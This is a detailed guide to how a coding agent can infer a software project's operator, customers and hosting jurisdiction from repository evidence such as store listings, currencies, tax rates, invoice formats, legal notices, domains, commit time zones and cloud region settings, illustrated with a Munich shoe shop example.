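An app's country list is better evidence of a deliberate choice in some stores than in others. Microsoft's store makes an app available in every possible market by default, including markets that Microsoft adds later (*Market selection*). For OpenAI's store for ChatGPT apps, a reply quoted in the thread *Allowed Countries Submission Question* tells developers to add each country's code by hand. An OpenAI list that includes Germany is therefore much better evidence that the developer chose that market than a Microsoft list that does.

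Even an accurate list of the countries where an app is sold only approximates where its users are. Apple and Google go by the country of the customer's account, so someone with a US account can install a US-only app while visiting Berlin. When a developer withdraws an app from a country, Apple keeps sending updates to people there who already have it. Bizness Apps' *Removing your apps from unneeded countries app stores* advises owners who don't want to comply with the GDPR to remove their apps from all EU countries, so that they will have no EU users. Removal doesn't guarantee that they will have no EU users, and the GDPR can also apply because a business has an establishment in the EU. An owner who followed the advice would still have made a decision about jurisdiction, but it wouldn't show in the code.

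The Korean App Store is a small exception, because fastlane has fields for a Korean age rating and for a trade representative's contact details, which the store can display. A developer who fills them in has probably prepared to release the app in Korea. The agent should first check that the contact details are real, because developers sometimes paste examples from documentation. fastlane's example combines an address in Cupertino, California, with an Austrian dialling code.

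### Currency and shop settings

Programs usually identify currencies by three-letter codes such as EUR or USD. The code that matters is the one the program sends to the payment company when it charges a card, since a long list of codes is usually part of a library. In the shoe shop, `currency: "eur"` in the payment code would be better evidence than a menu of 150 currencies or a euro sign in a page template.

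A euro setting narrows the possible countries to the 21 in the euro area and a few others that use the currency. A dollar setting narrows them much less. For example, YITH's *WooCommerce General Settings*, a tutorial for the shop software WooCommerce, sets up a fashion shop that is based in Spain, sells worldwide and charges in dollars.

WooCommerce, a free plugin that turns a WordPress site into a shop, stores the owner's settings in the site's database rather than the repository. WP Kama's *WC_Settings_General::get_settings_for_default_section* reproduces the settings code from version 10.8.1, which defaults to a store in California, prices in US dollars, sales to all countries and taxes switched off. An agent that searches a Munich shoe shop's repository for the currency may find only the plugin's USD default and wrongly conclude that the shop is American.

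The database can also have the wrong location and currency. On a WordPress support forum, alephmarket, who ran a network on which people could open their own shops, reported that shops were set to California and dollars when their owners skipped the setup questions. Documentation can also show a different default from the one in the installed code. WooCommerce's *Setting options*, which describes an interface that lets other programs read a shop's settings, has a sample with pounds sterling as the default currency, probably because the sample comes from an older version. An agent with permission to use that interface could read the actual values from the live shop.

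Euro prices in a WooCommerce shop are better evidence of where its customers are than dollar prices, because the software has never defaulted to euros. Either the shop's owner or the template's author chose them.

WooCommerce's *General settings* describes separate settings for the seller and the customers. The store address is where the seller is based. "Selling location(s)" are the countries whose customers can buy, and "Shipping location(s)" are where the goods can go. "Sell to all countries" is the default, so it is weak evidence that anyone planned to sell in New York, whereas someone had to choose a list containing only Germany and Austria. The default customer location can mislead, because the "Shop country/region" option sets it to the shop's own location, wherever the customers are.

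The checkout page is also an unreliable guide. A British bookseller posting as davidhaviland said all his customers were in the UK, but after an update his checkout asked for addresses in the American format and showed a US flag. WooCommerce's support staff couldn't reproduce the problem and suspected custom code or another tool. An agent relying on that page would have wrongly concluded that he had American customers.

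Some country settings are in the code. WooCommerce's *Change the default state and country on the checkout* tells store owners to add a few lines to their theme, and themes are often in the repository. A standard installation doesn't include those lines, so if they set the country to AT, someone wanted the checkout to default to Austria.

### Tax rates and registrations

A 19% tax rate fits several countries. It is the standard rate in Germany, Cyprus, Chile and Colombia, and was in Romania until the end of July 2025. Prices in euros narrow the list to Germany and Cyprus, and a second rate of 7% for items such as books would point to Germany, where that is the reduced rate. Temporary rate changes are even stronger evidence. Germany cut its standard rate to 16% from July to December 2020, so code that applies 16% to orders from those six months was almost certainly written for German VAT.

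A single VAT rate is also evidence of how the shop sells abroad. Since July 2021, an EU business that sells more than €10,000 a year to consumers in other EU countries has had to charge the VAT of the buyer's country. If the Munich firm charges everybody 19%, it probably sells almost entirely within Germany, or its foreign sales are below the threshold, or the code that calculates its VAT is wrong. The agent should mention the possible error to the developer if it also finds Austria and France on the delivery list.

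A table of every country's tax rates may also contain 19%, but it is a different kind of clue because it usually comes with a library, and the shop's code may use only one row. The agent should trace which country the code looks up. If the code uses the delivery address, the tax table adds no evidence beyond the list of delivery countries.

A lack of sales tax code in a repository is weak evidence that a shop has no American customers. American rates vary by state and often by city, and many shops leave the calculation to an outside service. Also, a seller with no physical presence in New York generally has to collect the state's sales tax only after more than $500,000 of sales and more than 100 transactions there in a year. The shoe shop could therefore ship to New York for years, and need the New York pricing notice, without any sign of New York sales tax in its code.

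Tax registration numbers are less likely to be in a repository by accident. A German VAT number is DE followed by nine digits, and an Austrian one is ATU followed by eight. Such a number shows that the business registered for tax in that country, though perhaps only because it keeps stock there. A number that begins with IM belongs to an EU scheme for collecting VAT on parcels worth up to €150 from outside the EU. In the shoe shop's repository, it would suggest that the shoes are sent from outside the EU to customers inside it. That fits the Delaware company better than the Munich firm, although EU companies can use the scheme too. The agent should rule out invented numbers such as DE123456789, which are common in templates and tests.

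### Invoice formats, identity numbers and payment methods

The best evidence in most repositories comes from features that take real effort to add and have almost no use outside one country, provided the agent is clear about whether they concern the operator or the customers.

Italy's electronic invoice format, FatturaPA, is mostly evidence about the operator. Since January 2019, most businesses established in Italy have had to send their domestic invoices as structured files through a government exchange system, and since January 2024 the duty has covered the smallest businesses too. In the code, the agent would see fields with Italian names such as CodiceDestinatario, the seven-character address of the recipient. A German shop doesn't need the format just because it sells to Italians. The format's absence doesn't rule out an Italian shop either, because online retailers generally have to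 give invoices only to consumers who ask for them.

In Mexico, a business creates the invoice file in a format called CFDI, and a certified provider checks and stamps it. Version 4.0 has been the only valid version since April 2023, and it requires the customer's tax number, name, postcode and tax regime. An agent can use this to date the code. If code in a repository still produces version 3.3 files, it hasn't been able to issue valid Mexican invoices for more than three years, so that part of the program is probably no longer used.

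Other invoice formats are less specific. Germany's ZUGFeRD, for example, is technically the same as France's Factur-X. Germany has required its businesses to be able to receive electronic invoices from other German businesses since 2025, and will require larger firms to send them from 2027 and the rest from 2028. The rule doesn't cover sales to consumers, so the shoe shop may have no German invoice code even if all its customers live in Hamburg.

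Code that checks national identity numbers is better evidence about users. A Spanish identity number has eight digits and a letter. The program divides the eight-digit number by 23 and uses the remainder to pick the letter from a fixed sequence, so 12345678 must be followed by Z. Brazil's personal tax number, the CPF, has eleven digits, the last two calculated from the others. These checks are stronger evidence when the form requires the number. A checkout that refuses every order without a CPF excludes nearly everyone who doesn't live in Brazil or have ties to it. An optional field, or a library that can check numbers from dozens of countries, is weak evidence.

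Local payment methods are good evidence about customers because they depend on where people have bank accounts. Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system, normally requires the payer to have an account with a Brazilian institution. Its payment codes contain the text br.gov.bcb.pix. India's equivalent, UPI, appears in code as links that begin with upi://pay, and it normally draws on an Indian bank account. Merchants in several other countries accept UPI from Indian travellers, so it is better evidence of Indian customers than of a business in India. No general law requires online shops to offer either method, so a shop without Pix may still have Brazilian customers who pay by card.

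The agent should check that the payment method is active. Merchants can often switch methods on and off on the payment company's website, so the shared payment code may list methods the shop doesn't offer, or omit all the ones it does. A listed method may also no longer exist. Giropay, a German bank payment system, closed at the end of 2024, so a Giropay button in the shoe shop would suggest that the shop once sought German customers and that nobody has reviewed the checkout lately.

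A Spanish identity check is weaker evidence of Spanish customers now that a coding agent can write one in a minute. Coding agents haven't made it much easier to register with a tax authority or open a merchant account, so an agent inferring jurisdiction should look for signs that the feature connects to a live system. These include the live address of a government service rather than its test address, or the name of a setting that holds a certificate. The agent doesn't need to read the certificate or any password.

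Software made for other businesses is the main exception. Odoo, an open-source business management program, has separate electronic invoicing modules for Italy, Mexico and many other countries. Each module took a lot of work to write and is useful in only one country, but together they show only that Odoo has users in many countries. Each company's own database records which modules it has installed.

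### Country-dependent branches and feature flags

A branch is a point where a program does different things depending on a condition. If the shoe shop's code has a line such as `if (country === "DE")`, it treats German customers differently from others, so its developers expected both. A feature flag also lets a program treat users differently, but it is controlled from outside the code, so a feature can be switched on for some users without a new release. The rules for who gets the feature are often stored in an outside service, so the agent may find a flag named `eu_price_notice` but not be able to see which users it applies to.

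A branch that displays a withdrawal notice to German customers shows more than a list of countries does, because it suggests that a developer, or a lawyer advising one, has thought about German consumer law. The agent can put its own notice in the same place and follow the same pattern, but it shouldn't assume that the earlier developer covered everything. Somebody who dealt with withdrawal rights in 2019 couldn't have dealt with the later duty on personalised prices, and careful handling of German law isn't evidence that anyone has considered New York law.

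When an agent finds a branch that depends on a country code, it has to read what the branch does, because the country can also be one where the operator refuses to do business. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, several American newspapers blocked visitors from the EU. Their code might have contained a full list of EU countries, which an agent that only counted country codes would have mistaken for a list of markets. Many branches also have nothing to do with law. Code that puts the postcode before the city for German addresses may just be part of an address library.

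Old branches can mislead the agent just as old payment methods can. A flag for a Swiss launch may have stayed in the code after the company abandoned the launch. The agent can check whether anything still uses the flag, whether the tests cover it, and when somebody last changed it. Even a working branch may serve a different deployment from the one in the task, as GitLab's hooks for its Chinese edition do.

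### How deliberate each clue is

No published study appears to have measured how often any of these clues matches the place where people use the software, so the ranking below is a judgement based on what somebody had to do to put each clue there. It assumes that the program was written for one business and that the clue is active, not a pasted example.

| Clue, from most to least deliberate | Mainly bears on | Reason for its place |
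|---|---|---|
| National invoice format connected to a live service (FatturaPA, CFDI) | Operator | Needs outside registration or a provider, and is nearly useless elsewhere |
| Genuine tax registration number | Operator's tax duties, sometimes customers | An authority issued it, though perhaps only because of a warehouse |
| Active local payment method (Pix, UPI) | Customers | Needs an agreement with a payment company, and few people elsewhere can use it |
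| Compulsory national identity number | Users | Turns away almost everyone from other countries |
| Country-dependent branch or flag | Users, often in several places | Somebody wrote separate behaviour, though perhaps to exclude a country or format an address |
| Short list of selling or delivery countries | Customers | Replaces a default of "everywhere" |
| Single tax rate fixed in the code | Customers or operator | Somebody entered it, but several countries share most rates, and templates include them |
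| Currency charged, if it differs from the software's default | Customers | Somebody chose it, but many countries may use it |
| Time zone that the framework doesn't supply | Operator, developers or users | Somebody chose it, perhaps for their own convenience |
| App-store listing folder | Readers of the listing | The store may dictate the territory, and a machine may have written the text |
| Translation file | Readers of the language | Volunteers and machines add languages where nobody sells |
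| Full list of currencies, tax rates or languages | Nothing in particular | Comes with a library |
| Untouched default (en-us, UTC, USD, "all countries") | Nothing in particular | Nobody on the project chose it |

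## What legal notices and domain names say about the operator

An agent can't tell how much the shoe shop's German text and euro prices prove without knowing who runs the shop. The seller's identity is most likely to appear in the repository's legal notices and domain names, but developers copy many of the notices from elsewhere.

### Terms of service

The shop's terms contain a governing-law clause, which states what law applies to disputes about the contract. The clause proves only that somebody wrote or copied it. Under Article 3 of Rome I, the EU regulation on which country's law governs a contract, the parties can choose the law of a country with which neither has any connection. A choice of Delaware law is an especially weak clue because many American companies incorporate there but work elsewhere, and other businesses copy their terms.

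When a consumer contract chooses another country's law, Article 6 preserves the mandatory protections of the consumer's home country, and the chosen law governs the rest. For example, a customer in Hamburg who buys shoes online can withdraw from the purchase within 14 days and return them, even if the terms choose Delaware law and forbid returns. Article 6 doesn't protect business customers or cover services that the trader supplies entirely outside the consumer's home country, such as a hotel stay abroad.

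In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon EU* (2016), the EU Court of Justice considered a clause that chose Luxembourg law. Amazon's Luxembourg company used the clause in its terms for sales to consumers in Austria, where it had no establishment, through a .de website. The Court held that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only Luxembourg law applies, when they also keep the mandatory protection of their home law. An agent that relied on the clause and the domain would have considered Luxembourg and Germany but missed the customers in Austria.

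If the shop's governing-law clause says that consumers keep the protection of the country where they live, whoever wrote it probably had European consumers in mind. A section headed "Widerrufsbelehrung", the German instructions on withdrawing from a purchase, is better evidence of sales to consumers in Germany or Austria because it has little use elsewhere. EU law used to require online traders to link to the EU's platform for resolving disputes. The platform closed in July 2025, so terms that still link to it are probably out of date.

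### The Impressum and company numbers

An Impressum is the page on which a German website identifies the business behind it. German law requires commercial sites to give a name, a postal address and an email address. Companies must add their legal form, an authorised representative and any entry in a public register, and businesses that have a VAT identification number must give that too. Austria has a similar duty, and Swiss law also requires online sellers to identify themselves, so the heading "Impressum" doesn't prove that the operator is German. The details below it are more useful, especially the company number:

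| Country | What the number looks like |
|---|---|
| Germany | HRB and a number, with the name of the local court that keeps the register |
| Austria | FN, up to six digits and a letter |
| Switzerland | CHE and nine digits |
| France | SIREN, nine digits for the business; SIRET, 14 digits for one of its premises |
| United Kingdom | Eight characters, usually all digits; Scottish companies have the prefix SC |

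A company number is strong evidence of where the company is established because an authority issued it and anyone can look it up. If the agent has web access, it should check that the register shows the same name and that the company still exists. In the shoe shop example, a genuine Munich HRB number would make the Munich firm much more likely to be the operator than the Delaware company, and the Delaware clause would probably be left over from a template.

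A company registration number doesn't show where the company's people work. In *Weltimmo*, the company was registered in Slovakia, but the court still had to consider whether it was established in Hungary. A VAT number is weaker evidence, because under a 2011 EU regulation, having one isn't enough by itself to show a fixed establishment for VAT purposes.

The agent should also check whose details the legal notice gives. A web agency that builds shops may have left its own Impressum in the project. "Max Mustermann, Musterstraße 1, 12345 Musterstadt" is the German equivalent of John Doe at 1 Sample Street, so nobody has filled in the template. A reference to "§ 5 TMG" means the text dates from before May 2024, when another statute replaced the TMG, or somebody copied it from an older notice.

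### Privacy policies and software licences

The GDPR requires a privacy policy to identify the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use the data. That name is usually better evidence about the operator than the rest of the policy. Some policies also name a representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of many companies that have no EU establishment but offer goods to people in the EU or monitor them there. A real representative's name therefore suggests that the operator is outside the EU and that somebody thought the GDPR applied to the operator. The European Data Protection Board doesn't count the representative as an establishment.

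The general wording of a privacy policy is much weaker evidence because it often comes from a generator, an online tool that asks the developer some questions and fills in a template. In *Is It a Trap?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the ten generators they examined could have produced 20.1% of the 46,472 Android app privacy policies they collected from Google Play.

The makers of six of the ten generators claimed that their policies conformed to both the GDPR and California's main privacy law. A policy that mentions both laws may therefore reflect the developer's choice of generator, even if the app has no users in Europe or California. Nine of the ten generators produced policies only in English, so an English policy in a German shop isn't a sign of English-speaking customers. The agent also can't rely on a generated policy as evidence that the operator has met its duties,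 because Pan and colleagues found that the generated policies did not fully comply with either law.

Generated policies can also be wrong about the app. Sun (2020), in *Quality Assessment of Online Automated Privacy Policy Generators*, found that some policies contained commitments inconsistent with what the developer had entered. If the shop promises in its policy to keep all data in the EU, the agent should check whether the code does so before treating the promise as fact.

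A missing policy is also weak evidence. Pan and colleagues drew their collection from a sample of 99,194 apps, of which 15.7% had no link to a policy and another 37.5% had a link that led to an error.

A software licence, usually in a file called LICENSE, gives other people permission to copy and change the code. It isn't evidence of where the code is deployed. A few licences specify which country's law applies to them. The French CeCILL licence is governed by French law, and the European Union Public Licence is governed by the law of the licensor's member state, or by Belgian law if the licensor is outside the EU. Those clauses cover disputes about the licence, so a shop in Chile can run on code under either licence. The copyright line may name the operator, but in a shop built on an open-source project it often names the project's original author.

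### What a country-code domain shows

A country-code domain is a two-letter ending assigned to a country or territory, such as .de for Germany. The organisation that runs the ending, called the registry, decides who can register names under it. According to AWS's *Geographic top-level domains*, some countries let anyone register, while others set restrictions such as residency. Canada's registry requires a connection with Canada, so a .ca domain is evidence that the operator has one, even if the site has no Canadian customers. Foreigners can register .de names, so a .de domain is informative mainly because people tend to choose it when they are in Germany or want to reach Germans.

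Google makes a similar inference when it decides which country a website is for. Its *Managing multi-regional and multilingual sites* describes country-code domains such as .de as a strong signal that a site is meant for a certain country. But Google treats 20 country codes as generic because users and site owners often see them that way. These include .io (the British Indian Ocean Territory), .ai (Anguilla), .co (Colombia), .me (Montenegro) and .tv (Tuvalu). When Google added .ai in 2023, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Treats .AI ccTLD As gTLD (Domains)* (2023) quoted Google's Gary Illyes as saying that "barely any" .ai domains try to target Anguilla.

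The agent shouldn't treat Google's list as complete. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Women's Contribution to Public Code* (Casanueva, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) used email domains to work out where programmers were. It discarded nine country codes because they are widely used outside the countries they represent, and three of those (.sh, .vg and .yt) are not on Google's list. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) adds Iceland's .is, which the site bible.is uses as an English verb.

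### How well domains match audiences and hosting

Even .de is only a rough guide to a site's audience. In *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024) used Chrome browser data to identify the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries and recorded their domains in May 2023. The .de ending accounted for 44% of the sites popular in Germany, 14% in Austria, 8% in Luxembourg and 7% in Switzerland. More than half of the sites popular in Germany had some other ending, so the shoe shop's .com is little evidence that it lacks German customers.

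These percentages are shares of each country's popular sites. They don't show what fraction of a .de site's visitors live in Germany, which is closer to what the agent wants to know. They also come from an early version of the research. The abstract of the published version, *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (2025), doesn't list domain endings among the paper's subjects.

In some countries, another country's domain is more popular than the national one. Akiwate and colleagues found that .fr was more common than the local domain in 14 countries and territories, including Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. In Kyrgyzstan, 22% of popular sites used Russia's .ru and only 12% used .kg. Americans rarely use .us, and .com accounted for 77% of the sites popular in the United States. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020), which used domains to assign web pages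 to countries, warns that this method probably over-represents countries like Estonia, where sites use the national domain extensively, and under-represents the United States.

A domain also doesn't reliably show who hosts the site. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues, 2021) matched domains under 19 endings to hosting companies. Local companies hosted most sites under the country codes, but American companies hosted most .ca sites, and German companies had a notable share of the Austrian and Swiss markets. The study used the hosting company's home country, so a site hosted in an American company's Toronto data centre would count as American.

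One .com address can serve many countries. Google's *Here's an update on our use of country code top-level domains* (2025) announced that all its national addresses, such as google.com.br for Brazil, would redirect to google.com. For a .com shop, the agent should look for country sections such as /de/ and /at/ in the page addresses. The "de" in /de/ could mean Germany or the German language, but /at/ beside it would suggest that both are countries. The page templates may also contain hreflang tags, which mark the language or region of each version of a page for search engines. A tag with de-AT is better evidence of an Austrian market than one with de.

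### Finding the operator's own domain

Most domains in a repository belong to somebody else, such as a payment company or a font library. The agent should look for the shop's own domain, for example in the links or sender address of its order confirmation emails. Projects published through GitHub Pages, GitHub's website hosting service, may have a CNAME file containing the site's own domain.

Many of the remaining domains are placeholders. The internet's standards body reserved example.com, example.net and example.org for documentation, along with every name ending in .test, .example or .invalid, so no shop can use them. Developers also make up names such as yourshop.de, which aren't reserved and may belong to someone else. If a domain occurs only in tests or in a sample settings file, the agent should assume it is a placeholder until it finds it in the code that runs the shop. The same applies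 to postal addresses in tests, since a developer may have chosen a Swiss one only to check that the form accepts four-digit postcodes.

A genuine domain may have no shop behind it. Zembruzki and colleagues traced 17 million domains to a single internet address that showed only a template page for unused names. Companies also register names in countries where they don't trade, to keep others from taking them. If the agent has web access, it can open the site and check whether anything is sold there.

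### Where the developers are

Each commit in the version control program Git records the author's name, email address and local time, including the difference from UTC. An offset of +0200 means the author's computer was two hours ahead of UTC. Researchers have used these details to estimate where programmers are.

A UTC offset alone fits many places. Rossi and Zacchiroli (2022), in *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions*, give the example of a commit at +0400 on 1 January 2012, which could have come from Moscow, Dubai, Armenia or Mauritius, among others. Azerbaijan also fits in January but not in August, when it was on summer time. An agent can compare winter and summer offsets in the shoe shop's repository too. If one developer's commits are at +0100 in winter and +0200 in summer, the developer could be in Munich, Vienna, Zurich, Madrid or Warsaw, but not in Lagos, where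 the offset is +0100 all year.

Many offsets are wrong or uninformative. In 2020, 22% of the commits in the study had an offset of zero, far more than the population of that time zone would explain. Rossi and Zacchiroli attribute the excess to causes such as wrong computer settings and errors in moving old projects to Git. Coding agents that work on rented servers may add more zero offsets, since such servers often run on UTC.

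*Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi and Zacchiroli, 2022) compares commit authors' names with name frequencies around the world to choose between places with the same UTC offset. The paper doesn't report an accuracy figure, but one of its checks gives reason to doubt the method. For commits with offsets between zero and +0300, this method placed 22.7% in Africa, while one based on email domains placed only 2.7% there. Rossi and Zacchiroli suspect that European names common in Africa caused the difference, and note that Eric is more popular in Ghana than in France or the UK. They present their results as meaningful only in aggregate, so an agent shouldn't use a name to decide where one developer lives.

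Email domains are more accurate but rarely indicate a country. Casanueva and colleagues used country-code endings and university addresses, and compared the results with the locations programmers gave on their GitHub profiles. The method found a country for only 9.6% of about 1.1 million people, and it was right for 88% of those. They also found that more than 90% of commits had a time-zone offset compatible with the author's stated country. This suggests most people state their location honestly, but it doesn't mean an offset can identify a country. Some email addresses are placeholders too, including about 38,000 occurrences of you@example.com, the sample address Git displays in its prompt for users to identify themselves.

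Even when commit time zones locate a developer correctly, the operator may be elsewhere. If the Munich firm hired a programmer in Warsaw, her commits would have the same offsets as if she worked in Munich, but commits from a programmer in Bangalore would wrongly suggest an Indian shop. Commit records are more useful for connecting a person to the operator. If someone with an email address at the shop's own domain added the Impressum and later corrected its postal address, the notice is probably genuine, wherever that person was at the time.

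## What cloud regions and deployment files say about the machines

The shoe shop's repository has one clue about its machines, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) region us-east-1. The live shop may not use that region, and even if it does, the team may have chosen it for speed or price. Deployment files can often show which region is in use, but the agent also needs to know how teams choose regions to judge what that implies about jurisdiction.

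### Where a region appears

The best place to start is usually the infrastructure-as-code, files that describe servers, databases and networks as text so that a program can create them. Many projects use Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, whose files end in .tf. Regions appear in several other places too, and they don't all describe the same machines:

| Where to look | Typical text | What is in that region |
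|---|---|---|
| Terraform provider settings | `region = "eu-central-1"` | Servers and databases |
| Terraform backend settings | `backend "s3" { region = "us-east-1" }` | Terraform's own record of what it has built |
| Build pipeline, the automated steps that test and release the software | `aws-region: eu-central-1` | Usually the machines or storage that receive the finished software |
| Environment template, such as .env.example | `AWS_REGION=us-east-1` | Often nothing, because it is a sample to replace |
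| Storage address | `shoe-photos.s3.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com` | One particular store of files |

A storage address in the live page templates is good evidence of the region, because an address with the wrong region usually fails and somebody would have noticed the missing photographs. An AWS bill or usage report is better because it records what the team used. These reports abbreviate us-east-1 as USE1 and the Hong Kong region as APE1.

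The machines that run the build pipeline may be in a different place from those that run the shop. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) calls on GitHub to show users which region each of its build machines is in. Customers don't connect to the build machines, so the location of those machines is weak evidence of where the shop runs.

### A default and the value in production

Suppose the agent finds us-east-1 in this Terraform file:

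```
variable "aws_region" {
  type    = string
  default = "us-east-1"
}

provider "aws" {
  region = var.aws_region
}
```

The file makes Virginia the fallback. According to HashiCorp's *Use input variables to add module arguments*, Terraform can take a variable's value from several sources, and the `default` has the lowest priority. An environment variable overrides it, and a terraform.tfvars file overrides both. Values set on the command line or in HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, have the highest priority.

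The agent should therefore find the command that releases the live shop, which is often in the build pipeline. If the pipeline runs `terraform apply -var-file="production.tfvars"` and that file sets `aws_region` to eu-central-1, the live shop is in Frankfurt despite the default. The file may be missing from the repository, since HashiCorp advises teams to keep files with sensitive values out of version control. Then the agent can tell that production has its own settings, but not whether they include the region.

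If there is no sign of an override, the default region is a reasonable guess. HashiCorp's *Terraform Variables* notes that teams often never override a default because it is the only value they intended. A variable with no default is less helpful because Terraform needs a value from another source before it can plan changes. The region may then be recorded only on HashiCorp's service or in the pipeline's private settings.

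The shop's own program may also need a region, for example to fetch photographs from storage. A region set in the code for one connection overrides the general setting. The general setting can differ between tools on the same machine. According to AWS, the current version of its command-line tool reads `AWS_REGION` before `AWS_DEFAULT_REGION`, while its Python library uses `AWS_DEFAULT_REGION`. If a template gives the two variables different values, a script and the shop it maintains may connect to different regions.

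### How two projects chose their regions

Rust Project's *Selection of AWS Regions* gives two criteria for choosing a region, price and closeness to users. When the project, which develops the Rust programming language, reconsidered its regions, most of its AWS resources were in northern California. Price mattered little because outbound traffic made up most of the bill and the differences between regions were not massive. Most of the traffic came from the United States, so the project chose us-east-2, in Ohio, as the default for new resources. For services it wanted to spread more widely, it added eu-central-1, in Frankfurt, which it preferred to cheaper Ireland because Frankfurt is more central.

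An agent that read only the resulting Terraform files could correctly guess that Rust has many American users. But the agent would be wrong to conclude from the Frankfurt region that the project had considered German or EU law, because the law of the users' countries was not one of the criteria.

GitLab chose an AWS region based on its connection to a service on Google's cloud. In 2025 GitLab was preparing to run "Cells", separate installations of its product that each hold some of its customers, on AWS. The service that directs requests to the right cell was already on Google's cloud. GitLab's *AWS Primary Region Selection for Cells Infrastructure* (2025) describes a test of the connection from two AWS regions, with five six-minute runs from each. The median response took 23.6 milliseconds from Virginia and 43.8 from Ohio. Virginia also handled 3,589 requests a second, compared with 2,031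 for Ohio, and GitLab chose Virginia.

Both candidate regions were in the United States, so the test could not have led GitLab to choose Europe or Asia, even if most of its customers were there. GitLab listed the geographic distribution of traffic as a consideration, but the test measured only the link to Google's cloud. GitLab also counted early access to new AWS features in Virginia's favour and the region's history of incidents against it. It did not list the law that applies to its users as a consideration.

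Two decisions can't show how often teams consider the law, and companies with strict legal duties may be less likely to publish their reasons. AWS's *What to Consider when Selecting a Region for your Workloads* lists compliance first, before cost, performance and the availability of services. If a bank followed this advice, its region would be more informative than Rust's or GitLab's. An agent therefore needs to know something about the operator before it infers a legal motive from a region.

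Operators may also choose a region because it is nearby, low-carbon or cheap. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Cloud Region Suggestions* recommends Ohio because it is the AWS region closest to the university, so the choice of Ohio is evidence about the operator. *Aceso* (2026), a study of reducing cloud software's carbon emissions, found that Stockholm was one of the lowest-carbon regions and the cheapest of the EU options it compared. A Spanish company might choose Stockholm for either reason without having any Swedish customers.

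Sometimes the repository's history contains the reason for choosing a region. Feitosa, Penca and colleagues searched 152,735 repositories with Terraform files for commit messages about cost (*Mining for Cost Awareness in the Infrastructure as Code Artifacts*, 2023). They found 538 relevant commits, and server location was one of 14 themes in them. An agent will therefore rarely find an explanation, but searching the history for the region's name takes seconds.

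### us-east-1 as a habitual choice

Django sets an American time zone by default, but AWS's standard programming libraries don't set a default region. AWS lists the default value of its region setting as "None. You must specify this value explicitly." Some other tools do supply a default. The Serverless Framework, which deploys programs to the cloud, uses us-east-1 if a project doesn't choose a region.

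Developers who have to specify a region often copy it. *us-east-1 or Somewhere Closer?* (Vogel, 2026), an introduction by an AWS employee, says that many tutorials and AWS examples default to us-east-1, and describes beginners who leave the region menu on whatever it showed when they first signed in. *Decide on Primary AWS Region*, by Cloud Posse, a consultancy that sets up cloud systems, says us-east-1 is "(or used to be)" the default region for most AWS users, but recommends another region because us-east-1 has had the most interruptions.

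So us-east-1 in the shoe shop's repository may mean only that someone followed a tutorial. A less common region, such as ca-west-1 in Calgary, is more likely to be deliberate, though the operator may have picked it because their office is nearby.

### How common each region is

No published count of cloud regions in public repositories turned up. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) comes closest. It counted about 417,000 public Terraform files on GitHub for AWS, 101,000 for Microsoft's Azure and 80,000 for Google, but didn't divide them by region.

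Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, measures traffic to live servers by recording which cloud regions its network contacts. Its Cloud Observatory covers the servers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Cloudflare's *Cloud Observatory connection metrics improvements* (2026). TechnologyChecker's *How Much of the Internet Runs on AWS?* (2026) calculates that us-east-1 received 44.15% of the AWS requests in this data in the third quarter of 2026, up from 39.51% a year earlier. The three largest US regions together received 67.25%.

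This concentration already existed in 2013, when AWS had far fewer regions. *Next Stop, the Cloud*, by He, Fisher and colleagues, looked for AWS servers behind the subdomains of a million popular websites that year. Of the subdomains that used AWS's rented servers, 74% used servers in Virginia and 16% used servers in Ireland.

These figures make us-east-1 weak evidence of American users. Americans make up well under a tenth of the world's internet users, so a group of US regions that receives two-thirds of AWS requests is probably serving many people elsewhere. The agent can't derive an exact probability from these percentages, though, because they cover only sites that use Cloudflare and they count requests, so one busy site can outweigh thousands of small shops.

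Cloudflare can also change how it assigns requests to regions. In late August 2026, the share of Azure requests that it labelled "global routing" fell from about 51% to about 5% within days. TechnologyChecker attributed the drop to a labelling change, since Microsoft was unlikely to have moved so much traffic that quickly.

### Content delivery networks

The machine that answers a customer may be outside the cloud region. A content delivery network stores copies of a site's pages and images on servers in many places, called edge servers, so that visitors can load them from nearby. According to Cloudflare, its edge servers request any content they haven't stored from the site's own server, called the origin. Cloudflare (2025) reported a presence in 330 cities across more than 125 countries or regions. A customer in Hamburg might therefore load a shop's photographs from a server in Germany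 but send the order to one in Virginia. An agent can't infer a shop's market from the network's list of cities, because small and large shops use the same network.

A content delivery network can also put a misleading region into the repository. If a shop uses AWS's CloudFront with a security certificate from AWS's certificate service, the certificate has to be in us-east-1, which is in Virginia. A shop with all its servers in Frankfurt may therefore have a Virginia setting just for the certificate. The agent should check what else uses that setting before it reports that the shop runs in the United States.

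CloudFront's `geo_restriction` setting can limit the site to visitors from listed countries, so a list with only Germany and Austria would be strong evidence of where the shop wants its customers to be. The agent should be careful with a list of the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, because it may have been copied from the example in Terraform's documentation.

### Backups, staging sites and self-hosted copies

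A second region often holds a backup. GitLab backs up its cells in us-east-2 for reliability. Companies have since gained another reason to keep copies far apart, as Cloudflare (2026) reported that military action had affected large providers' cloud infrastructure in the Middle East. A shop in Dubai that added a backup in Mumbai this year may have no Indian customers.

The backup still matters for laws about where data is stored. If an Indian payment company keeps its main database in Mumbai and a nightly copy in Singapore, an agent that checks only the main database could miss a violation of those laws. The agent should also look for replication settings and backup jobs. According to AWS, what a team creates in one region doesn't exist in another unless the team explicitly uses a replication feature.

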